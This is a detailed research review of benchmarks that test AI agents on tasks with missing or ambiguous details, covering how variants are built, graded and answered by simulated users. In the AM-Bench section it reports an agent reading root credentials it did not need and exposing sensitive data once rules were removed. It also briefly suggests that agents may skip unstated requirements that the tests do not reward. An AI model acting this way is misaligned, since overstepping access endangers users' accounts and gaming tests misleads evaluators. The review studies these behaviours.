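Pu and colleagues look for new tasks after running an agent three times on each variant. As before, $c$ is the number of successful runs and $k$ is the number of different terminal states, or lists of passed and failed checkpoints. Their definitions are

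$$\text{outcome-critical: } c = 0, \qquad \text{new task: } c = 0 \text{ and } k = 1.$$

By these definitions, every new task is also outcome-critical. The values of $c$ and $k$ alone can't distinguish new tasks from other outcome-critical tasks, because three agents that all give up at the same point also have $c = 0$ and $k = 1$. A terminal state also doesn't record what the agent produced, so if a task has only one checkpoint, every failed run has the same terminal state.

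A judging model, Gemini 3 Flash, therefore makes the final decision. It reads the shortened statement and the agent's final responses from all the runs, then decides whether every run reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the task as written. If the agent assumed anything that the statement doesn't contain, the judge must conclude that the task is incomplete.

This filter removed 18 of the 233 variants made by deletion, or about 8%. No run had succeeded on 164 of the 233, so about one in nine of those apparent failures had become a different task.

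The filter probably misses some new tasks. Suppose an agent completes a new task correctly in 80% of runs and makes an unrelated mistake in the rest. The chance that all three runs are correct is 0.8³, or 51%. In the other 49% of cases, the runs would usually differ, and the variant would stay in the collection as outcome-critical. The researchers would then blame missing information for failures in which the agent had followed its instructions.

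The filter also isn't designed to remove variants with several reasonable results. An agent that picks grey for the deleted header colour in the spreadsheet task has made an assumption, so the judge shouldn't label the variant a new task, and the variant stays in the collection.

Pu and colleagues say they exclude requests with several valid interpretations, but they instruct the model that writes the variants to create a request that an agent "could reasonably interpret" in multiple ways. Some variants therefore probably have more than one defensible result.

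### AM-Bench's seven versions of each task

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, contains examples of all three situations. Its 48 tasks include scheduling meetings, transcribing audio and repairing software. The team adapted 28 of them from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, and 20 from Harness-Bench, which compares the programs that run language models as agents.

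Each of a task's six variants makes one of three kinds of information either ambiguous or missing:

- the goal, meaning what the agent should produce
- the context, such as which data and tools to use
- the constraints, such as which files the agent must not open

The team tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four agent programs (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each combination attempted every version three times, which gives

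$$48 \times 7 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 20{,}160$$

runs, or 2,880 for each type of version. Runs had a limit of five minutes, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

A run succeeds only if the grader finds it both complete and compliant. A run is complete if the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. It is compliant if the agent's log shows no forbidden action.

| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Successful in all three runs |
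|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 23.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, most agents broke no rules but didn't finish. In the line-counting task, an agent can't know that it should count the lines unless something outside the shortened request reveals the goal. The full request names a submission tool called file_submit_linecount, which would be a strong hint if the tool keeps that name in the variant. Clues like this may explain some of the 12.5% of runs that succeeded.

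Agents asked for help in 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal, which was a sensible response. Almost all of those runs failed because nobody answered. These failures account for about 30 percentage points of the 87.5% failure rate, or over a third of all failures with a missing goal.

A task with an ambiguous goal has several reasonable results. Most people would take "a suitable summary" of the file to mean a short description of its contents, but the grader still requires the number of lines.

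The sales-report task shows how a deletion can remove more than researchers intend. The full request includes a sample submission with sales of 1,300 for the north, 500 for the south and 400 for the east, and a total of 2,200. Both versions with altered context omit this sample. If those figures are correct, an agent with the full request could copy the answer, and some of the drop in success would come from the missing answer.

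The models also ranked differently across the versions, so a model's score on the full tasks was a poor predictor of how well it would do with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did best on the full tasks but came fourth and fifth on average across the six variants. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last on the full tasks but first when the goal was missing.

### Failing an agent for breaking a rule it never saw

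The finished runs with missing constraints all failed because Huang and colleagues apply the same rules to all seven versions, "including undisclosed requirements". Keeping the definition of the intended task fixed lets them compare the same work under different amounts of information. They also report completion and compliance separately, so readers can see how much work the agents finished even though none of these runs complied.

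This makes practical sense because a user who forgets to mention that some files are private still doesn't want the agent to open them, and a leak does the same damage with or without a warning in the request. Huang and colleagues advise developers not to assume that an agent has permission to take an action just because it is able to.

Some rules are so ordinary that people rarely state them. When the constraints were deleted from a task to create a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 in Codex finished all three runs, but it also read an account profile and the root credentials, which control the whole account. It read neither in its three runs with the full request. A careful contractor would leave the root credentials alone without being told, so it seems fair to expect the same of an agent.

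*Relic* (2026), a paper on organizations of AI agents, takes the opposite view of hidden requirements: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification requires a program to read JSON and CSV files, a tester may use files the programmer has never seen, but shouldn't fail the program because it can't read YAML.

The case for applying a hidden rule is much weaker in AM-Bench's meeting-scheduling task than in the storage bucket example. The full version bans the use of readiness or validation material, and its tool descriptions support the ban by warning that the readiness profile exposes private information, that the validation packet contains protected credentials, and that neither is needed. The version with the constraints missing drops both the ban and the warnings, and describes one tool simply as "Get the complete validation packet for this task."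 Its request also adds an invitation to use readiness or validation material, so an agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests.

This may not be an isolated mistake. The team's instructions for writing variants allow the variants to include guidance to inspect such material whenever the constraints are missing. In a comparison of 33 tasks, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed sensitive data in none of the 99 runs with the full request, but did so in 56 runs with ambiguous constraints and 98 with missing constraints. Both the deleted warnings and the added guidance could have contributed to the exposures.

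The score of exactly zero also suggests that the variants steered agents towards the forbidden material. Agents could finish the full tasks without it, so a cautious or uninterested agent should sometimes have ignored it in the variants too, but this happened in none of the roughly 2,231 completed runs. Removing the ban without adding an invitation would show how much of the effect comes from the missing rule alone.

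LHAW's filter would probably remove many of these variants. In 67.0% of the groups of three runs with missing constraints, the agent finished the work in all three runs, but none succeeded. If the three answers also matched, a judge reading only the shortened request could reasonably conclude that the agent had completed a new task.

The zero is therefore useful for estimating how much omitting a rule might harm a user. It is much weaker evidence that agents disregard rules, because the agents weren't given the rules and some requests encouraged them to do the opposite of what the rules said.

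### Gaps in the original tasks

Even a full task may omit something that its grader checks. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in coding benchmarks, including DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks written from scratch. Their auditing system, TestJack, released in October 2026, takes solutions that have passed a benchmark's official tests and uses a language model to write further tests. It keeps a new test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it.

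Sometimes the new test checks a requirement that the task statement doesn't explicitly contain. TestJack then looks at every model with at least one officially passing solution and calculates the share $\rho$ for which most of those solutions fail the new test. If

$$\rho > \frac{1}{2},$$

it labels the requirement ambiguous and blames the task statement rather than the solutions. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks were underspecified. So were three of 13 tasks from SkillsBench and both of the tasks that the team checked from SWE-Marathon.

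Yao and colleagues examined two of the DeepSWE tasks closely. One involves a log window that can scroll automatically to the newest entry. The programmer has to add a flag called is_following_end, but the task statement doesn't define it. The flag could mean just that the window is at the end of the log, or also that automatic scrolling is on. The two readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 solutions used the first reading, but the reference solution used the second.

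In the other task, a monitoring program announces a recovery after a set number of successful checks. With the number set to two, all seven solutions reported two consecutive successes at recovery. The reference solution reset the counter before reporting, so it gave zero. The task statement doesn't specify when to reset the counter, and either choice is coherent.

In both cases, TestJack's new test accepted only the reference solution's interpretation. The official tests had not checked the disputed behaviour, so these gaps had not caused any of the solutions to fail. The gaps would affect results if researchers added the stricter tests to their grader.

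The figure of 29 is only a rough estimate because it is based on what models do, not on what a careful reader could infer. Yao and colleagues point out that agents may understand an unstated requirement and skip it because the official tests give no credit for it. The rule can also wrongly treat a requirement as clear if most models happen to make the same guess as the reference solution.

In other benchmarks, the official tests enforce choices that the task statement leaves out. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task statement and its tests. They flagged a task if both models concluded that the tests would reject some reasonable correct solution. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). On 206 tasks not used to develop the models' instructions, the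 two models together flagged 89% of those with known excessive requirements and 4% of those that seemed sound.

In one flagged issue, a date form in Django, a Python web framework, crashes when someone enters an extremely large year. The test requires the repaired form to return the exact text "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the issue. A programmer could reasonably return the submitted values instead, since the form already does this for other invalid dates, but that repair would fail the test. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a helper function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the issue.

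A deletion can seem less harmful than it is when the full task already leaves out a requirement. The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. If an agent usually fails the full version because of an unstated requirement, removing more details can't lower its score much. Asking the simulated user for the requirement may not help either, if that user knows only what the original issue contains. Vijayvargiya and colleagues shortened all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, so their averages include the flagged tasks.

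A missing sentence doesn't always make a software task unfair, because the agent can also read the code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* distinguishes ambiguity that nearby code or a project's conventions can resolve from requirements that are "not reasonably inferable". Aggarwal and Hu's judges didn't see the code, so they may have flagged some tasks whose missing details a programmer could have worked out by reading it.

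### Fixing the grader, answering questions or dropping the variant

Researchers can change the grader to accept every reasonable result. Aggarwal and Hu tried using a language model to loosen the tests for 108 flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model produced usable new tests for 93 of them and left the tests for the rest unchanged. Of 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the requested repair, 61% passed after the change.

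Some of those solutions may still be wrong. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the solutions that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them, the solutions the researchers inspected fixed the reported fault but missed a closely related one. One loosened test for a flagged task accepted any absolute path containing "pylint", including a plainly wrong one.

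Loosening the grader also changes what a deletion experiment measures. If the spreadsheet grader accepts any header colour in the shortened task but only sky blue in the full one, the two versions aren't a matched pair, because their grading differs. If it accepts any colour in both, deleting "sky blue" can't lower the score. A looser grader can measure whether the agent did something defensible, but not how often the user got the intended colour.

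If the original task is missing a requirement, adding it to the statement is often better. One sentence and an example would settle each of the two DeepSWE cases. Adding back a deliberately deleted detail would undo the deletion, but researchers should repair the full task before they delete anything from it.

Letting the agent ask questions can make an impossible variant possible without changing the original grader. The researchers then need a reliable source of answers, and their results depend partly on whether the agent asks. An agent is unlikely to ask when the shortened request seems complete. In AM-Bench, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints, compared with 31.8% of runs with a missing goal. A request for "all users" gives an agent even less reason to ask whether the user wanted a particular age group.

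The remaining option is to drop the variant, which is simple but can take a lot of reviewing. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, for a total of over 5,000 reviews. The final collection had 500 problems, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges still flagged nearly a quarter of those.

Discarding every variant that has become a different task also removes a kind of omission that can do real harm. If an analyst forgets to specify the users' ages, the agent may return a complete and accurate list of all users, with no sign that it includes people the analyst didn't want. Researchers could keep such variants in a separate group and measure how often the result differs from what the user intended, without counting the difference as the agent's mistake.

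## How is the deleted detail given back, and how is the agent scored?

If an agent asks which age group the analyst had in mind and waits, but nobody answers, it scores no better than an agent that gives up, while an agent that guesses may be right by chance. Most researchers therefore provide a simulated user. How much asking seems to help depends partly on what they allow that user to reveal.

### What the simulated user reveals

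Suppose a shopper wants blue sandals in size 5.5, but the request leaves out the colour and size. If the agent asks only about the colour, it learns either the colour alone or both details, depending on the rules.

| Collection | What the agent receives when it asks |
|---|---|
| LHAW | the exact value of any deleted detail it asks about |
| Ambig-SWE | any fact it asks about from the full issue, and the locations of the files to change |
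| WebShop-Clarification | the whole original request, whatever it wanted to know |
| Ambiguous WebShop | every requirement it asks about, even several in one message |
| Ambiguous BrowseComp-Plus | one clue for a broad question, or the matching clues for a specific one |

The LHAW rule keeps the user's answers closest to the deleted detail, because the user can't add hints or fill gaps in the original task. Pu and colleagues usually have the user answer any other question by telling the agent to use its best judgement, which permits it to guess. In the MCP-Atlas tasks, the user instead says that it isn't sure or can't remember, which may send the agent back to its tools. Some of the difference in results between the benchmarks could therefore come from the user's replies.

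In *Ambig-SWE*, the user can also reveal file locations, which agents working from the full issue never received. This can make asking look more helpful than it would if the user returned only the deleted details. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom asked for the locations. If it had solved the issues where it got them at the same rate as the other issues, its resolve rate would have been less than one point lower. The same adjustment lowers DeepSeek-V2's resolve rate from 7.3% to 4.6%, or from 59% of its full-issue performance to about 38%. The adjustment is rough because the agents decided when to ask for locations.

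WebShop-Clarification, Matsnev's set of shopping requests, has the most generous rule. The agent only has to choose an action called request_clarification, without writing a question. This is enough to test whether an agent notices that something is missing, but an agent with no idea what to ask gets as much help as one that knows exactly what is missing.

Ambiguous BrowseComp-Plus, by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, has a much less forthcoming user. In it, an agent answers 699 research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The user holds between two and 20 clues and answers a broad request for more information with only one, starting with the strongest. An agent may therefore need many questions to recover what one request would return in WebShop-Clarification. The user also sees short excerpts from the documents that support the answer, so it may reveal more than the researchers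 removed.

How the user discloses information can even reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues also tried their review step, which blocks questions judged unnecessary, on customer service tasks. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review raised the average reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when customers followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic, so the team recommends testing agents with both.

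### Loss, recovery and gain per question

Agents are usually scored on the full tasks and on the underspecified variants, with and without the chance to ask questions. On the MCP-Atlas part of LHAW, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the full tasks, 47% of the variants when it couldn't ask questions, and 78% when it could.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from deletion | 100 − 47 | 53 points |
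| Recovery through questions | 78 − 47 | 31 points |
| Share of the loss recovered | 31 ÷ 53 | 58% |
| Gain per question | 31 ÷ 207 | 0.15 points |

Opus asked about 207 questions in 300 runs, three on each of 100 variants. One percentage point is one variant, so Opus solved one more variant for about every seven questions.

Gain per question is hard to compare across experiments because it depends on the number of variants. If Pu and colleagues had used 200 variants and Opus had behaved the same way, it would have asked twice as many questions for the same 31-point recovery, halving its gain per question. The published values for the tasks from TheAgentCompany are also doubtful, because they are roughly double what the reported question rates imply. They include the highest published value, 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro.

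On MCP-Atlas, where the published values do fit the question counts, the scores rank the models differently:

| Model | Loss | Recovery | Share recovered | Questions | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53 | 31 | 58% | 207 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 32 | 67% | 186 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 32 | 55% | 484 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 26 | 48% | 162 | 0.16 |
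| Gemini 3 Flash | 49 | 21 | 43% | 139 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both recovered 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked 2.6 times as many questions to do so. Sonnet also recovered a larger share of the points it had lost, but this lead is less certain because the selection of tasks probably inflated the full-task scores of Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. That would exaggerate their losses and make the share they recovered look smaller.

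The share of the loss recovered also becomes unstable when the loss is small. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 scored 88% on the full tasks, 69% on the variants and 91% when it could ask questions, so it lost 19 points and recovered 22, or 116%. The 100 variants come from only 75 original tasks, so the averages for the full tasks and the variants weight some tasks differently.

Even the recovery score can include changes unrelated to the answers. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet in the runs where it could ask, its average checkpoint score was 7 points higher and its pass@3 was one point lower. Chance may explain both changes, or the added instructions about asking may have changed how the model worked. To separate these effects from the value of the answers, researchers could add runs in which the agent can ask but the user always replies "I don't know".

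When recovery is incomplete, the agent may have asked a poor question or misused the answer. Pu and colleagues had a model judge 50 runs in which Opus asked something and still failed. The judge found that the questions were badly targeted in 68% of the runs, for example because they missed a critical detail, and that Opus failed to use the information properly in only 12%.

Counting questions treats a hard or pointless one the same as an easy and necessary one. It also usually means counting messages, and one message can contain several questions. In Zhang and colleagues' customer service and shopping tasks, agents without a limit sent an average of 2.84 messages, containing 5.39 separate questions. The team therefore charges each message a cost based on two ratings from a judging model:

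$$\text{cost} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right).$$

Here $r$ is how easy the message is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and $v$ is how worthwhile it is to ask, from 0 to 10. A message with $r = 16$ and $v = 8$ has a cost of 1.4 units. To check the measure, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time.

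GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than 7 points of reward from asking per unit of this cost, and no other model gained more than 3.3. On the telephone service tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

### AM-Bench's estimate without a simulated user

Huang and colleagues avoid choosing an answering rule because nobody in AM-Bench answers at all. They note which runs include an explicit request for information or permission, then estimate how those runs would have ended with complete information:

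$$\text{estimated success} = (1 - C)J + CF.$$

$C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. $F$ is the average success of the same model, in the same agent program, over its three runs on the full version of that task. A run scores $J$ if the agent didn't ask and $F$ if it did. For example, if an agent asks, waits and fails on a task that it solved in two of its three full runs, the run scores 0.67.

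| Version | Observed success | Estimated success | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

In the observed results, a missing goal does more harm than an ambiguous one, but the estimate reverses that order. Agents asked about a missing goal in nearly a third of runs, so the estimate counts many of those failures as likely successes. They rarely asked about missing constraints, and the formula doesn't raise the score of a run in which the agent doesn't ask.

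The formula assumes that when an agent asks a question, it gets back all the missing detail and then performs as well as it does on the full task. An irrelevant question therefore earns as much credit as a precise one. If an agent opens a forbidden file before asking, the formula replaces that violation with the agent's record on the full task. The formula can occasionally lower an agent's score, because an agent that asks but succeeds anyway may have its success replaced by a lower average.

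Experiments with simulated users suggest that the assumption is usually too generous. In *Ambig-SWE*, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-task performance after asking questions, and DeepSeek-V2 reached 59%. If the AM-Bench agents had reached only those percentages after asking about a missing goal, the estimated gain of 24 points would shrink to about 21 or 14. The tasks are different, so these figures only indicate how much the estimate depends on the assumption.

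The formula treats every agent the same, with no simulated user whose mood or wording could favour one of them. But it still raises the scores of agent programs that encourage questions. Across the six altered versions, agents asked questions in an average of 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. NullClaw's observed success rate was 2.3 points below Codex's, but its estimated rate was 6.4 points above Codex's estimated rate.

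### How busy is the user?

An agent's readiness to ask also depends on what researchers tell it about the user. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on the 100 MCP-Atlas variants with the original instructions and with three versions that each added a short note about the user. Without questions, Sonnet passed an average of 39.3% of the checkpoints.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoint score | Gain per question |
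|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Very busy and not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |

The same model asked more than twice as many questions when told that the user was waiting as when told that the user was busy. Compared with the original instructions, the note about a waiting user led to 80 more questions but only 2.3 more points. The gain in points could be due to chance, but the increase in questions is much too large for that.

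Sonnet did become choosier, asking an average of 0.99 questions per run when the deleted detail was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when agents could manage without the detail and the user was busy. However, the notes include instructions as well as a description of the user. The agent is told not to guess in one note and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details in another. To learn how an agent responds to a busy user, researchers would need notes that describe how busy the user is without giving advice about guessing.

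A single figure for the benefit of asking questions is therefore incomplete without the instructions given to the agent. Testing the agent with several versions of the instructions, including one that only mentions the question tool, would show how much of the result comes from the model's default behavior.

### Signs that a request has been edited

In all four versions of that experiment, Sonnet also had a stronger hint, the sentence "This task may be missing critical information" in Pu and colleagues' standard instructions. An office worker who had forgotten a detail would be unlikely to include that warning. The instructions also mention an automatic grader that looks for exact answers, which discourages guessing.

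Other experiments contain similar hints. Matsnev's shopping instructions describe the clarification action as a way to get missing details. They give colour and size as examples, which are the kind of detail he deleted. In Ambiguous BrowseComp-Plus, the user ends the first message by offering a few more details if the agent needs them.

These hints are reasonable for testing what an agent can do with answers, but they are a problem for testing whether it would have asked unprompted. The simplest control is to run the agent on the full tasks with the same instructions and question tool, then count its questions. An agent that asks just as often when nothing is missing is responding to the hint. Pu and colleagues' published question counts cover only the variants, so this comparison isn't possible for LHAW.

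The proportion of shortened tasks matters too. In Matsnev's collections it is half. An agent that sees one task at a time can't know this, but it affects what counts as a good score. If an agent asks every time, half its requests are justified and it misses no gaps, so its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.67.$$

On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 was the only one of the five models to beat this with Matsnev's main method, scoring 0.76. On the household tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS beat it, each scoring 0.72. The comparison is approximate because the scored runs don't divide exactly in half.

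Real requests may lack details much less often. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the shortened shopping requests and 39% of the full ones, so about two-thirds of its requests for clarification were justified. If only a tenth of requests were incomplete, the same habits would make just 19% of them justified:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.83}{0.1 \times 0.83 + 0.9 \times 0.39} = 0.19.$$

Researchers can deal with this by publishing the two rates separately, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues do. Readers can then work out the result for any mix of complete and incomplete requests.

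The wording of a variant can also reveal that it is a variant, as with the short summaries in *Ambig-SWE* or LHAW's instruction to put cell values "in their cells". One check is to train a simple program to tell full tasks from variants using only length, punctuation and the presence of code. If the program does as well as the agent, the agent's success is poor evidence that it understood what was missing. Another check is to have the model that wrote the variants also rewrite full tasks at about the same length, without removing anything the agent needs. If the agent asks for clarification on these rewrites, it is reacting to their style.

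LHAW's benign variants, which agents reliably solved without the deleted detail, offer a partial version of this test. On the tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants and 58% of runs on benign ones. When it was instructed to write a plan first, those rates were 77% and 88%, so it asked more often on the benign variants, where it had less need to. There are only 15 benign variants, and an agent that asks before exploring can't yet know that it will find the answer. Still, GPT-5.2 evidently wasn't asking mainly because it was stuck.

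Clumsy editing can also damage parts of the task that were meant to stay intact. To detect this, researchers could add the deleted detail back as a separate sentence at the end of the variant and test the agent on it. If the agent still succeeds less often than on the full task, the editing probably removed or confused something that isn't on the list of deletions.

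## What do real users leave out of their requests?

A variant can pass all of these checks and still be a request that nobody would send. The most direct evidence of what people omit is an analysis that Kim and colleagues published in August 2026. They compared 718 first requests to coding agents with 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which supply many of the shortened software tasks.

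GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each request into the kinds of information covered by GitHub's standard issue forms. The examples in the table are invented, and the percentages are the shares of requests that contain each kind.

| Request | Information | Example | Real requests | Benchmark issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Problem statement | the server crashes on empty input | 99.8% | 100.0% |
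| Bug fix | Desired behaviour | it should return an empty list | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix | Steps to reproduce | submit a blank form | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix | Environment | Python 3.12 on Windows | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fix | Additional information | a link to an earlier discussion | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| New feature | Problem statement | add a dark theme | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| New feature | Motivation | the white screen is tiring at night | 8.9% | 96.1% |
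| New feature | Additional information | the date of an earlier proposal | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real requests, 64.2% contained only a problem statement. Including those whose only other content was "additional information" raises the share to 88%, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. The tone also differed, with GPT-5.4 classing 87% of the real requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark issues as formal.

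Some of these omissions are sensible. People who file GitHub issues write to maintainers who can't see their computer, so the form has fields for software versions and steps to reproduce the fault. A coding agent usually works in the user's copy of the project, where it can check the versions and run the program itself. Desired behaviour is harder to recover because it may exist only in the user's head. Users stated it separately in only 5.4% of bug reports, but a complaint that the server crashes implies that the server should keep running.

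Because the categories come from a form, they also don't separate out some details that matter to an agent. A user might name the file to change, choose a library or forbid changes to the database. The analysis would count all of these as problem statement or additional information, so it can't show how often users include them.

### Whose requests are these?

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford University collected the sessions behind this analysis for *SWE-chat* (2026). They search GitHub for public projects that contain logs from Entire, an open-source tool that records developers' conversations with coding agents and stores them alongside the project's code. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. Kim and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions, about the size of the first release in April. In that release, 85% of the sessions came from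 Anthropic's Claude Code.

These users are early adopters who work on open-source projects and agreed to publish their logs. The logs include no private company code, and about 16% of the sessions in the September release come from Entire's own code repository. Failed sessions are probably missing too, because the logs don't reach GitHub if the user abandons the agent's work. A request too vague to produce anything usable might therefore never enter the collection.

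The logs also lack images. When a user types "make it look like this" and attaches a screenshot, the screenshot gives the agent a lot of detail, but the log contains only the text.

Kim and colleagues narrowed the snapshot further by taking the first message of each session and keeping the 1,589 that asked for new code or help with debugging. They then discarded 871 of these, mostly because the user hadn't written the text. The discarded messages included 523 plans written by Claude Code, which can draft a plan before it changes any code.

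The 88% describes only the requests that people wrote themselves. Leaving out the plans makes sense in a study of how people write, but agents also received them as instructions, and a plan is probably much more detailed than a typed request. The share of sparse requests among all those that agents received is therefore likely to be lower. Even if every discarded message was detailed, the roughly 630 sparse requests would still be about 40% of the 1,589.

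Users can also put information in standing files such as AGENTS.md, which many projects use to give instructions to every agent that works on the code. A user who never mentions the team's formatting rules may have written them down there months ago. Kim and colleagues exclude such files when they measure request length.

### What fills 1,427 characters?

The real requests average 1,427 characters, or roughly 240 English words, which is surprisingly long for messages that mostly contain one kind of information. Kim and colleagues compared them with four software benchmarks, whose task descriptions average between 1,672 and 2,776 characters. The real requests are therefore about 85% as long as the descriptions in the benchmark with the shortest average.

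Kim and colleagues don't break down the length, but pasted text is a likely explanation. They told GPT-5.4 to count program output and error messages as part of the problem statement. A user who pastes in a long error log and types "fix this" above it has therefore sent a problem statement and nothing else. A few messages like that could raise the average a lot. If nine requests have 150 characters each and the tenth has 12,920 because it includes a log, the average is

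$$\frac{9 \times 150 + 12{,}920}{10} = 1{,}427,$$

even though nine out of ten users typed only a sentence or two. The median length would help to show whether the real requests follow this pattern. Another possibility is that people put a lot of ordinary description into the problem statement. The requests in Kim and colleagues' own benchmark average 1,417 characters, although they contain only a problem statement and, in some cases, additional information.

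Pasted text matters when judging *Ambig-SWE*, because its GPT-4o summaries remove most of it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the summaries with real vague issues and found that the real ones contained more code, error messages, links and stray remarks. The real issues also had more references to particular files and lines, and more information about reproducing the fault. The team found no trait that was more common in the summaries.

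Vijayvargiya and colleagues reply that some real issues are just as vague as their summaries, and that the links and conversational style may not affect the agents, which can't open outside pages. Those points are reasonable, but they don't address the missing code and error messages, which an agent can use. An error message often names the function that failed, so the agent can find it even if the user never explained what should have happened.

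The comparison also covers only GitHub issues, and chat requests seem different. Few of the bug reports in SWE-chat included steps to reproduce the fault, and even fewer stated the desired behaviour. If pasted output does make up much of these reports, a realistic shortened issue would keep the error message and drop the explanation around it, which is nearly the opposite of what the *Ambig-SWE* summaries do.

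### After the first message

Kim and colleagues read only first messages because SWE-bench gives an agent one statement and no further conversation, but real users often send more messages. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that it had failed after about 46% of prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues quote a correction in which the user points out a data field that the agent had overlooked.

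A short first message may therefore be only part of the request. The user may expect to see a first attempt and then explain what is wrong with it, which can take less effort than writing everything down in advance. If so, the user would supply the missing details later, and a benchmark that treats the first message as the whole request exaggerates what the user left out.

How often users send only one message depends on the tool. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), Slinko, Golubev and Titov analyse 4,782 agent sessions from programming software made by their employer, JetBrains. The user sent just one message in 50.9% of these sessions. They also classify 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections in the same way, including conversations exported from coding agents with the tools SpecStory and DataClaw.

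| Source | Sessions with three or more user messages | What users asked for in those longer sessions |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | 33% | bug fixes and new features most often, along with many questions |
| SpecStory | 52% | much the same, with more planning |
| DataClaw | 59% | mainly running commands, in short messages |
| SWE-chat | 70% | mainly running commands and planning |

Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single log is realistic for every purpose, and that benchmark designers should name the users they have in mind and measure what those users do. Their study covers the types of task and their order but doesn't record which details are missing, so it can't show whether JetBrains users omit the desired behaviour as often as SWE-chat users do.

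First messages in the JetBrains sessions average 30.7 words, about an eighth of the rough word count for Kim and colleagues' requests. This difference casts doubt on how long a typical request is. Part of it probably arises because the JetBrains average includes simple questions and greetings. Still, researchers who copied the length of SWE-chat requests would probably write requests far too long for JetBrains users.

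### Gaps that cause trouble

A user's later complaint can reveal that a detail missing from the request mattered. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such complaints in 20,574 sessions from SpecStory and SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 identified 16,118 episodes in which the developer's objections revealed a misunderstanding or a failure. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of them, and in 44.10% of those cases the developer had left an important gap in the request. In one such case, the developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and the agent built a page that loads more results as the reader scrolls.

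Multiplying the two percentages gives

$$0.2695 \times 0.4410 = 0.119,$$

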